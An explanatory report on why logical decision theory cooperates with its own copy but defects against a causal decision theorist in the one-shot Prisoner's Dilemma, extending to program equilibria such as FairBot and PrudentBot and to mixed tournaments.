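# Why logical decision theory defects against a causal decision theorist in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

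## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the two decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists accept that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. They disagree about which probabilities to use when something is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the closest thing the field has to a standard view, an agent considers only the causal consequences of its act. Under logical decision theory (LDT), a family of newer theories developed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own decision algorithm. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an LDT agent cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a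 CDT agent.

### The game and its assumptions

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name and the story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. This report uses the version from Arbital, an explanatory website where Yudkowsky and collaborators set out LDT. Two bank robbers sit in separate cells, each facing a year in prison, and each can testify against the other. Testifying takes a year off the witness's sentence and adds two years to the partner's. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and testifying counts as defecting. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that robber goes free and the other serves three.

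Subtracting each sentence from three turns the years into payoffs, where more is better. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. The sizes of the payoffs matter only when a player is unsure what the other will do.

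Arbital's version assumes that each player cares only about their own payoff and gives no weight to honour or reputation. The players cannot communicate or enforce a deal, and each moves without seeing the other's move. They play only once. Over many rounds, a player would have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, because defecting now may provoke the other player to defect later. A single round removes that reason, so cooperation would need a different justification to be rational.

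People most often object to the assumption that the players are selfish, since real accomplices may like each other. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, written as a dialogue with an imaginary journalist, compares the selfish player to the perfectly rolling sphere of a physics lesson. A selfish player wants one thing, which keeps the example simple, but the theory doesn't require people to be selfish. Players who aren't selfish in the usual sense can also face the dilemma in the table above. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, two charities, each convinced that its own mission matters more, meet the same philanthropist in private, and each knows something damaging about the other.

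### The case for defecting

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is one point better either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, not whether the other player is rational. Yet two players who both accept the argument get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

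The argument assumes that the other player's chance of cooperating is the same whichever move Player 1 considers. Let *p* be that chance. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, because both calculations use the same *p*.

Without that assumption, the answer can change. Let *x* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that Player 1 cooperates, and let *y* be the same probability given that Player 1 defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*x* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*y*, so cooperating is better whenever *x* exceeds *y* by more than one half. Everyone in the debate accepts this arithmetic, but they disagree about what "given" means and therefore about whether *x* and *y* can differ.

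### Three readings of "given my choice"

The three main answers are CDT, LDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), the older rival of CDT. In all three, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the choice and adds up the results. The theories differ in how they define that probability. In the table, *a* is an act, *o* is an outcome, and *Q* is the agent's decision algorithm.

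| Theory | The agent's question | Probability of an outcome given the choice |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Which act would be the best news to learn I had taken? | $P(o \mid a)$ |
| CDT | Which physical act of mine has the best causal consequences? | $P(a \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} o)$ |
| LDT | Which output of my decision algorithm yields the best outcome? | $P(\ulcorner Q = a \urcorner \triangleright o)$ |

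An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probability and treats its own act as evidence. If it thinks the other player reasons much as it does, it might put *x* at 0.9 and *y* at 0.1. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so it cooperates.

The standard complaint is that this amounts to managing the news. Arbital's example assumes that toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, makes people fonder of cats. A vet has certified that the cat in front of you is free of it. Petting the cat cannot infect you, but it is evidence that you are already infected, so an EDT agent does not pet it. Causal and logical decision theorists both think this is a mistake. Arbital overstates the agreement, however, when it calls the evidential formula "almost universally agreed to be wrong". In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) themselves report substantial disagreement over whether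 CDT or EDT is better, and they note that some refined versions of EDT give the causal answer in cases of this type.

A CDT agent asks a counterfactual question instead. Philosophers usually explain the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is about what would have happened had Oswald acted otherwise, and most people doubt it. CDT uses probabilities of conditionals like the second, which are written with the symbol □→. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a precise method for calculating them. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, sets the value of its own act directly, recomputes everything downstream of the act, and leaves the rest unchanged.

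In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing Player 1 does causally affects the other player's move. For a CDT agent, *x* therefore always equals *y*, so the dominance argument holds and the agent defects.

Like a CDT agent, an LDT agent asks a counterfactual question, which is why LDT's proponents consider it closer to CDT than to EDT. A CDT agent imagines a different physical event, its hand moving toward the other button, while an LDT agent imagines a different result of the calculation that moves the hand. If that calculation also affects what happens elsewhere, the LDT agent has to consider those effects too.

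### Two calculators

The result of a calculation can matter beyond the place where someone performs it, though this may seem odd. Arbital's dialogue illustrates this with two pocket calculators, one on Earth and one on Mars. If someone enters 2 + 2 on each, both display 4. No signal passes between the planets, and none could arrive in time. The displays match because both machines compute the same sum, which has only one answer. It would be strange to reason that the calculator on Mars might as well display 5 while every other calculator in the universe went on displaying 4.

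Yudkowsky and Soares use the sum 6288 + 1048 to make the idea more exact. If you see one working calculator show 7336, you can be confident that another, given the same sum, shows 7336 too. You can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit, so the tie can be weaker or stronger. They distinguish this tie from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours match, but the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green. They call the tie between the displays subjunctive dependence. This report calls it logical dependence. Another agent's choice depends logically on yours if it would be different had your algorithm produced a different output, even when there is no causal link between you.

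LDT can therefore treat the cat and the accomplice differently. The parasite does not compute anything about your decision, so refusing to pet the cat would not make you any healthier. But another player who works through the same decision by the same procedure is like the second calculator. An LDT agent facing such a player will not imagine its own procedure concluding "defect" while the other player's identical procedure concludes "cooperate".

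A causal decision theorist can reply, as Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* concedes, that CDT agents who imagine acting otherwise picture one physical variable taking another value and make no claim about algorithms. The calculator example therefore does not refute CDT. It does show that outputs can be linked without a signal, which leaves open whether a rational agent should consider such links when it decides.

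### The formula

Arbital writes the LDT rule as follows:

$$Q(s) = \Big( \underset{\pi_x \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{o_i \in \mathcal{O}} U(o_i) \cdot P(\ulcorner Q = \pi_x \urcorner \triangleright o_i) \Big)(s)$$

- $Q$ is the agent's decision algorithm, meaning the whole calculation now running.
- $s$ is the agent's sense data, whatever it has observed.
- $\pi_x$ is a policy, a rule that fixes an action for each thing the agent might observe, and $\Pi$ is the set of all the policies available.
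- $o_i$ is a possible outcome, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all of them, and $U(o_i)$ is the utility of that outcome to the agent.
- $\ulcorner Q = \pi_x \urcorner$ is the proposition that, as a matter of logic, the algorithm's output is the policy $\pi_x$.
- $P(\ulcorner Q = \pi_x \urcorner \triangleright o_i)$ is the probability of the outcome on the supposition that this proposition is true.
- "argmax" picks out the policy for which the sum is largest.

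The agent takes each policy in turn, supposes that its own algorithm outputs that policy, and works out how good the world would then be on average. It selects the best policy and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the agent's situation. The final $(s)$ represents this lookup.

Most of this machinery is unnecessary in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who observes nothing before moving has only two policies to compare, "cooperate" and "defect". So *x* is now the probability that the other player cooperates on the supposition that $Q$ outputs "cooperate", and *y* is the same probability on the supposition that $Q$ outputs "defect". The player still cooperates if *x* exceeds *y* by more than one half. The choice then depends on who the other player is, since a copy's move depends logically on $Q$ and a CDT agent's does not.

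Nobody has a general method for calculating the formula's ▷ term. An algorithm has only one output on a given input, so supposing that it had another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and logicians don't agree on what follows from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by giving the agent a graph that already shows what depends on its algorithm's output. Pearl's method then works as before, with the output in place of the act. They call the question of where such a graph would come from "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

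Arbital's defence is that philosophers have often taken causal counterfactuals as given, too. That is a fair reply to those philosophers, but less fair to Pearl's version of CDT, which explains how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that their own equation has shakier foundations. The gap matters least when two agents run exactly the same algorithm, because the dependence between their choices is then obvious. It matters more when the other player is only somewhat similar.

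### From superrationality to functional decision theory

The idea behind LDT is older than the name. Philosophers have argued about choices that correlate with events they do not cause since 1969, when Robert Nozick discussed Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already foreseen someone's choice. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied a similar idea, which he called superrationality, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the game has one rational answer, two rational players will both find it, so they should compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This reasoning works only when the players are alike in the relevant way. LDT generalises it by having the agent consider what depends on its algorithm's output, which it can do even when the other player reasons quite differently.

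The theories in the LDT family appeared over about a decade, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* gives most of the dates. Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish a rival theory soon. Dai's first version chose single acts, but a follow-up in February 2010 moved to choosing whole policies, so that the agent picks the best overall policy instead of updating its beliefs on what it sees and then picking an act. Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). It adds the output of the agent's algorithm to a causal graph as a separate node and applies Pearl's method to that node. Functional decision theory (FDT), the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, is the one Arbital treats as the most general form of LDT, and the formula above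 is Arbital's statement of it.

The Arbital introductions date from about 2016, and the FDT paper appeared in October 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, presented FDT to an academic audience in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

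## Why the same rule cooperates with a copy and defects against a causal decision theorist

In Arbital's dialogue, two strangers must each privately press a button marked C or D, for the payoffs in the table above, in dollars. The imaginary journalist reasonably guesses that a selfish CDT player presses D and a selfish LDT player presses C. The expert replies that a CDT player who met an LDT player would then earn more, which is "not much of a recommendation for a decision theory". The CDT player would leave with $3 and the LDT player with nothing.

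The expert does not say what the LDT player does instead. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) states that an FDT agent stops cooperating when its opponent does not share its decision function, and gives a CDT agent as an example of such an opponent.

An LDT player defects against a CDT player because defecting gets it 1 and cooperating gets it 0. The expert's remark could suggest that it is trying to beat the other player, but by assumption it cares only about its own payoff. It would defect even if it didn't know the other player's payoffs.

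### The argument in steps

1. An LDT player compares the possible outputs of its algorithm by how things would turn out if the algorithm had each output.
2. A CDT player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma defects, whatever it believes about the other player's move.
3. So the CDT player would defect if the LDT player's algorithm output "cooperate", and it would also defect if that algorithm output "defect".
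4. The LDT player would therefore get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.
5. So the LDT player defects.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a CDT player defects whatever it believes. Even if it correctly predicts that the LDT player will cooperate, it treats that move as a fact its own act cannot change. It therefore still defects, and the LDT player gains nothing by being predictable.

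Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* lists some players whom an LDT agent should not defect against, including a fair-minded agent who is good at predicting what the LDT agent will do. Such an agent may reason quite differently from the LDT player, but its move would still depend on the LDT player's, whereas a CDT player's move would not.

The argument assumes that the LDT player knows whom it is facing and that neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Under those assumptions, another CDT player would also defect, and so would an EDT player who was certain of facing a CDT player, because news of its own cooperation would not change what it expected the other to do. The dispute is over LDT's advice to cooperate with a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories agree whenever the agent's act causes everything correlated with it.

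### One test for every opponent

In both cases, the LDT player uses the test given earlier and cooperates when *x* − *y* is more than one half, where *x* is the other player's chance of cooperating if the LDT player's algorithm outputs "cooperate" and *y* is the chance if it outputs "defect".

| Opponent | *x* | *y* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | LDT player's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
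| An exact copy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| A CDT player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Someone who always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Someone whose move matches 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Cooperate |

The 80% figure comes from Topper, whose payoffs are 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. Cooperating then has an expected value of 5.8 and defecting 5.2, so cooperating is still better. In both games, the two choices break even when the other player matches 75% of the time, so defecting is better against a player who matches only 70% of the time.

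The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs. In the standard table, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. The threshold is the first amount divided by the second. Arbital also considers a game that gives each player 100 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 101 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 100*x* and defecting 1 + 100*y*, so the threshold falls to 0.01. Even a small chance that the two players reason alike might be enough to make cooperating the better choice.

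Against a known CDT player, however, *x* − *y* is exactly zero. Raising the rewards of mutual cooperation lowers the threshold but never to zero, so the LDT player defects no matter how much both players lose as a result.

### What makes a copy different

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the copy case with larger sums. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and both know they reason the same way from the same considerations. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

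Two CDT agents follow the dominance argument, defect, and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent knows that her twin is following the same reasoning as she is, so she asks how that reasoning should end. She gets $1,000,000 if it ends in "cooperate" and $1,000 if it ends in "defect", so she cooperates, and so does her twin.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the disagreement between CDT and FDT to two ways of imagining a change of policy. In their version of the dilemma, both players are programs with the same source code, which a computer must compile into a form it can run. A CDT agent imagines a physical change, in which the code compiles differently on one machine and the other machine is unaffected. An FDT agent imagines a logical change, in which the code compiles differently everywhere, so both players change.

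Their analysis also shows that LDT's cooperation comes from how it imagines alternatives, not from choosing whole policies. A version of CDT that chooses policies but imagines only physical changes still defects against its twin. Telling a CDT agent more about the situation wouldn't help either. Topper points out that even if the agent drew a graph in which one decision function governs both moves, it would cut the link between that function and its own act before comparing its options.

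Two players count as copies here if they settle this one decision by the same procedure, even if they differ in other ways. Two accountants with different memories and tastes get the same total from the same column of figures. Two players can likewise reach the same answer to a simple game if each works it out from the payoffs and the same facts about the other. The more their decisions depend on mood, upbringing or half-remembered arguments, the less of the procedure they share, and the closer *x* comes to *y*.

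An experiment by Hofstadter, recounted on Arbital, suggests that ordinary people are far from being copies of one another. Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each against all the others at once. Each cooperator would receive $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from the defectors, while each defector would receive $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Fourteen defected and six cooperated (Arbital's page reverses these numbers), so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15.

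The first seven replies, five defections and two cooperations, already roughly matched that split, so the friends' choices were to some extent typical of one another. But a player would have gained by cooperating only if at least seven of the other nineteen would have switched with them. Arbital's rough estimate is that two of the thirteen later players would have switched with an average early one.

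### Matching moves and dependent moves

An LDT player defects against a CDT player because the CDT player would defect whichever move the LDT player chose. Their moves match, since both defect, but this doesn't mean the LDT player can ignore the outcomes in which the moves differ. It can do that with a copy, so there it compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

The LDT player's move matches the CDT player's only because the LDT player defects. If its algorithm output "cooperate", a copy would also cooperate, but the CDT player would still defect. The LDT player could not learn this difference from a record of a thousand games in which nobody cooperated, so it has to know something about how its opponent decides.

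The LDT player also doesn't cooperate just because its opponent is kind. It defects against someone who cooperates 80% of the time regardless of what it does, for whom *x* and *y* are both 0.8. It also defects against someone who always cooperates, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. Arbital compares this opponent to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, and says that decision theorists of every school would defect against the rock.

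This separates LDT from the Golden Rule, which the journalist in the dialogue partly confuses with it. Someone who treated others as they wished to be treated would cooperate with the rock and with the CDT player. The expert in the dialogue gives another example, Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish driver who reads faces well finds a selfish traveller dying in the desert, and will drive the traveller to the city only if the traveller will really pay $1,000 on arrival. The two don't reason alike, and neither cares about the other. An LDT traveller still pays, because the decision about paying matters both at the cash machine and, earlier, in the face the driver reads.

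### Is the copy's move already fixed?

Causal decision theorists object that a copy is still a separate player in another room. It may have already chosen, and whatever it chose, its opponent does better by defecting.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this reasoning holds the wrong thing fixed, since two runs of the same procedure must give the same output, just as the two calculators must. If the shared procedure determines the twin's move, it also determines the agent's, and she is carrying it out. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that she causes her twin to cooperate.

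They conclude that every way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance cannot show which way is right. That seems correct, but it applies equally to FDT, whose notion of dominance is no more neutral than CDT's.

Arbital also argues that the outcome an agent imagines for the act it takes should match what then happens. Suppose a CDT player thinks its copy is as likely to cooperate as not. It calculates that defecting is worth 2, defects, and gets 1. The argument is weaker against a CDT player who understands its own theory, because that player will expect its copy to defect and correctly calculate 1. It will still value cooperation, the option it rejects, at 0, while an LDT player in its place would value it at 2. Watching CDT players could not settle who is right, since they never cooperate.

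### Supposing the impossible

LDT also still lacks a general way to suppose that an algorithm had a different output. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains the problem in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Proofs by contradiction also start from a false supposition, but there mathematicians accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" therefore implies both that the twin defects and that the twin cooperates.

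Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people cope with such suppositions in practice. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be impossible. A player that is still deliberating is in a similar position, because it does not yet know what its algorithm will output. It also needs to work out only how other players' moves would differ with that output.

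The strength of this reply depends on the opponent. Arbital concedes that the graphs LDT's proponents use may not be able to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. That is enough when the opponent is a copy, but for the player who matches 80% of the time, someone has to supply the 0.8 and the 0.2 by hand. MacDermott and colleagues call the lack of any way to discover such figures FDT's "epistemic problem".

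The case of the CDT opponent requires far fewer assumptions. Its procedure outputs "defect" whatever it believes about the other player, and anyone can check this without supposing anything impossible. LDT's proponents need only add that a different output from the LDT player would not change that procedure.

### Which players count as running the same algorithm?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about what depends on what. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive" there. Nothing inside the machines determines which reading is correct. MacAskill concludes that there is also no fact about whether a player faces a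 copy.

An LDT player can avoid part of this problem because it needs to know how the other player would move, not whether the two of them run "the same" algorithm. An opponent wired like the foreign calculator would defect if the LDT player's algorithm output "cooperate" and cooperate if it output "defect". Against that opponent, *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the LDT player defects and collects 3.

But MacAskill expects the problem to recur for any account of dependence. Under most theories of computation, one physical process can count as running many algorithms at once, so some part of the US economy might count as running FDT. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's critique, agrees that a successful account must rule this out and calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. Demski adds that we also need facts about which computation a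 system is running for other purposes, such as saying whether an organism is suffering.

Another of MacAskill's examples concerns the line between dependence and mere correlation. Suppose Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. A predictor could then beat chance by asking where people come from, without modelling their reasoning. Two Scots in a Prisoner's Dilemma might make the same choice for a similar reason. MacAskill thinks FDT would most naturally treat such a link as a coincidence and ignore it. Demski suggests some of it could be real dependence, if a shared upbringing shaped how the players reason. Neither can put a number on *x* − *y*, and LDT gives no definite advice without one.

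### What counts as doing well

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz is not persuaded and calls FDT's advice in the twin case "insane", though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Eight years later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) still describes the debate as an impasse.

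Schwarz argues that which theory "does better" depends on the comparison. Two FDT twins do better than two CDT twins, but if the other player's move is held fixed, whoever defects does better. And if someone set out to punish FDT agents, agents would do better following almost any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a fair problem, payoffs depend on what agents do, not on how they decide. The twin dilemma is fair in this sense because its payoffs depend only on the two moves. But the reply does not settle what to hold fixed, which was the original dispute.

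Both critics think CDT can explain the appeal of cooperating. MacAskill would judge acts and characters separately. On his view, defecting is the right act, but it may be right to be a cooperative person if the game will be repeated or if other people can tell what one is like. Most of these reasons for being cooperative disappear in a single game with no reputation at stake.

Schwarz would instead build CDT agents who care about others. If a player values her clone's payoff as much as her own, cooperating gives a combined payoff of 4 instead of 3 when the clone cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the clone defects. Cooperation becomes the dominant choice, and the problem of logical counterfactuals never arises. But if her concern extends to strangers, she will also cooperate with a selfish CDT player, who will defect. She then gets 0 and the other player gets 3, which she prefers to mutual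 defection. An LDT player cooperates with its copy without caring about the copy's payoff, so it has no reason to cooperate with the CDT player.

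## What changes when the players can read each other's code or do not know whom they face

So far the LDT player has known what kind of opponent it faces. If both players are computer programs, the LDT player could find this out by reading the other program's source code before moving. The game is still one-shot with the same payoffs, but each player now takes part by submitting a program. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

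### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Cooperation that depends on both programs having identical code is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make both defect.

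A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. But if both programs try this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever moves. Some newer programs avoid this regress by occasionally acting without simulating the opponent (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because code can be turned into numbers. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

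Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. The programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then PA can prove *P*.

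The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let *S* be a sentence equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic.
2. Suppose *S* is provable. PA can then also prove that *S* is provable, and the two together give a proof of *P*.
3. By the theorem's assumption, *P* is true if it is provable. So if *S* is provable, *P* is true.
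4. That is exactly what *S* states, so this reasoning has proved *S*.
5. Since *S* is provable, *P* follows.

Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. PA can prove this from the two programs' code, which is all Löb's theorem requires. PA therefore proves *P*, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because a FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The two programs can have different code and even be written in different programming languages.

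### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 when it could have had 3, so it does worse there than an LDT player would. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates with a program *X* if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that *X* cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that *X* defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

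PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent. The second condition screens out programs that would cooperate with anyone.

| Opponent | Provably cooperates with PrudentBot? | Provably defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
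| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA doesn't prove this falsehood. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. Once the second condition is met, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if they can prove that the other does, so they cooperate by Löb's theorem, as before. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason.

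A CDT program still defects here, because reading the other program's code gives it no causal influence over the other's move. So there is no proof in PA that it cooperates, and PrudentBot defects too, giving each player 1. But a causal decision theorist choosing which program to submit could have good reason to submit PrudentBot, because the submitted code causally affects what the other program reads.

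PrudentBot's second condition concerns how the opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that something like it is unavoidable. A program of this type that examines only how its opponent behaves towards it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot, because in both cases it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. To tell the two apart, it must also examine how they would treat a program that defects.

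No program, including PrudentBot, can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot is also not a full decision theory, since it handles only one game. Its designers say that their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

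### Programs with limited resources

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined above, search through infinitely many proofs, which no physical computer can do. Critch studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters, and used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small for them to complete any proof, both defect. A further theorem extends the cooperation result to two different programs, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Their limits on proof length must be large enough and allow for the length of the opponent's code.

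It is still unknown how large *k* has to be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a particular proof system as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized the theory of resource-bounded programs in the proof-checking language Lean. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length, its theorem states that dependence.

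Barasz and colleagues expected all their programs to have bounded versions, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. The result about CDT opponents doesn't depend on the answer, because a bounded FairBot also defects against any program that defects against it. However long it searches, a sound proof system contains no proof that such a program cooperates.

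Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that receive partial information about their opponents, ranging from the opponent's exact code to nothing. With no information, submitting a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. LDT players who share an algorithm might still cooperate in that case, but some of their opponents may not share it.

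### Ninety-nine LDT players and one CDT player

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*, discusses an example by Wei Dai. Ninety-nine LDT players and one CDT player each play every other player once. Everyone knows how many players there are of each kind, but nobody knows which kind they are facing.

If the LDT players cooperate, each gets 2 from each of the other 98 LDT players and nothing from the CDT player, for a total of 196. The CDT player defects against all 99 and gets 297. If the LDT players defect, everyone gets 99. An LDT player wants to maximise its own total, so it cooperates to get 196 rather than 99, even though the CDT player then finishes 101 points ahead.

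Let *q* be the chance that an LDT player's opponent is another LDT player whose move depends on its own. If these linked players cooperate, each expects an average of 2*q* per game, because it gets nothing against CDT opponents. If they defect, each gets 1. The linked players therefore cooperate when *q* is more than one half. This is the earlier test with *x* equal to *q* and *y* equal to zero.

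With 51 LDT players and 49 CDT players, the LDT players would still cooperate, since each would get 100 by cooperating and 99 if they all defected. Each CDT player would then get 201. With 50 of each kind, the LDT players would defect and everyone would get 99.

Dai had described a smaller version in 2009. Two AIs run timeless decision theory, an early member of the LDT family, and cannot modify themselves. You design a third AI, and the first two see its code. A host then picks two of the three at random to play, without telling them whom they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

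If you submit a CDT program, each of the two timeless AIs, if picked, has an even chance of facing the other. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to it and defecting 1, so it cooperates, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays. A timeless program in its place would get 5, so submitting the CDT program is the better choice even for a logical decision theorist. This result depends on Dai's payoffs, because under the standard ones each timeless AI would value both moves at 1.

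### Was the tournament fair?

Yudkowsky denies that CDT itself explains the CDT player's success. Suppose one player instead followed LDT-Prime, a slightly different logical theory whose followers' choices are not correlated with those of the other LDT players. That player would also defect and get 297 points, and would still do better than CDT on problems such as Newcomb's. He argues that the advantage comes from being unlike the majority. That seems right, but it doesn't help an ordinary LDT player, because if one decided to switch to LDT-Prime for the extra points, the others would reason the same way and switch too.

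Yudkowsky also argues that the tournament is unfair. Dai's original version gives the two kinds of player different opponents, so Yudkowsky compares them in the same place, against 98 LDT players. An LDT player there gets 196 by cooperating and 98 by defecting, because the others would defect too. A CDT player would get 196 by cooperating but gets 294 by defecting. The same output therefore has different consequences for the two algorithms. This doesn't happen in the twin dilemma, where every agent faces its own copy.

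A CDT player would not accept this standard of fairness. It treats the other players' moves as fixed, so it concludes that either player would have earned the same for the same act. Yudkowsky illustrates the disagreement with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days ago Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices, bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the LDT algorithm would choose to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the money. A CDT agent takes it, remarks that Omega has already gone, and thinks the LDT agent has passed up $20 that was available to anyone.

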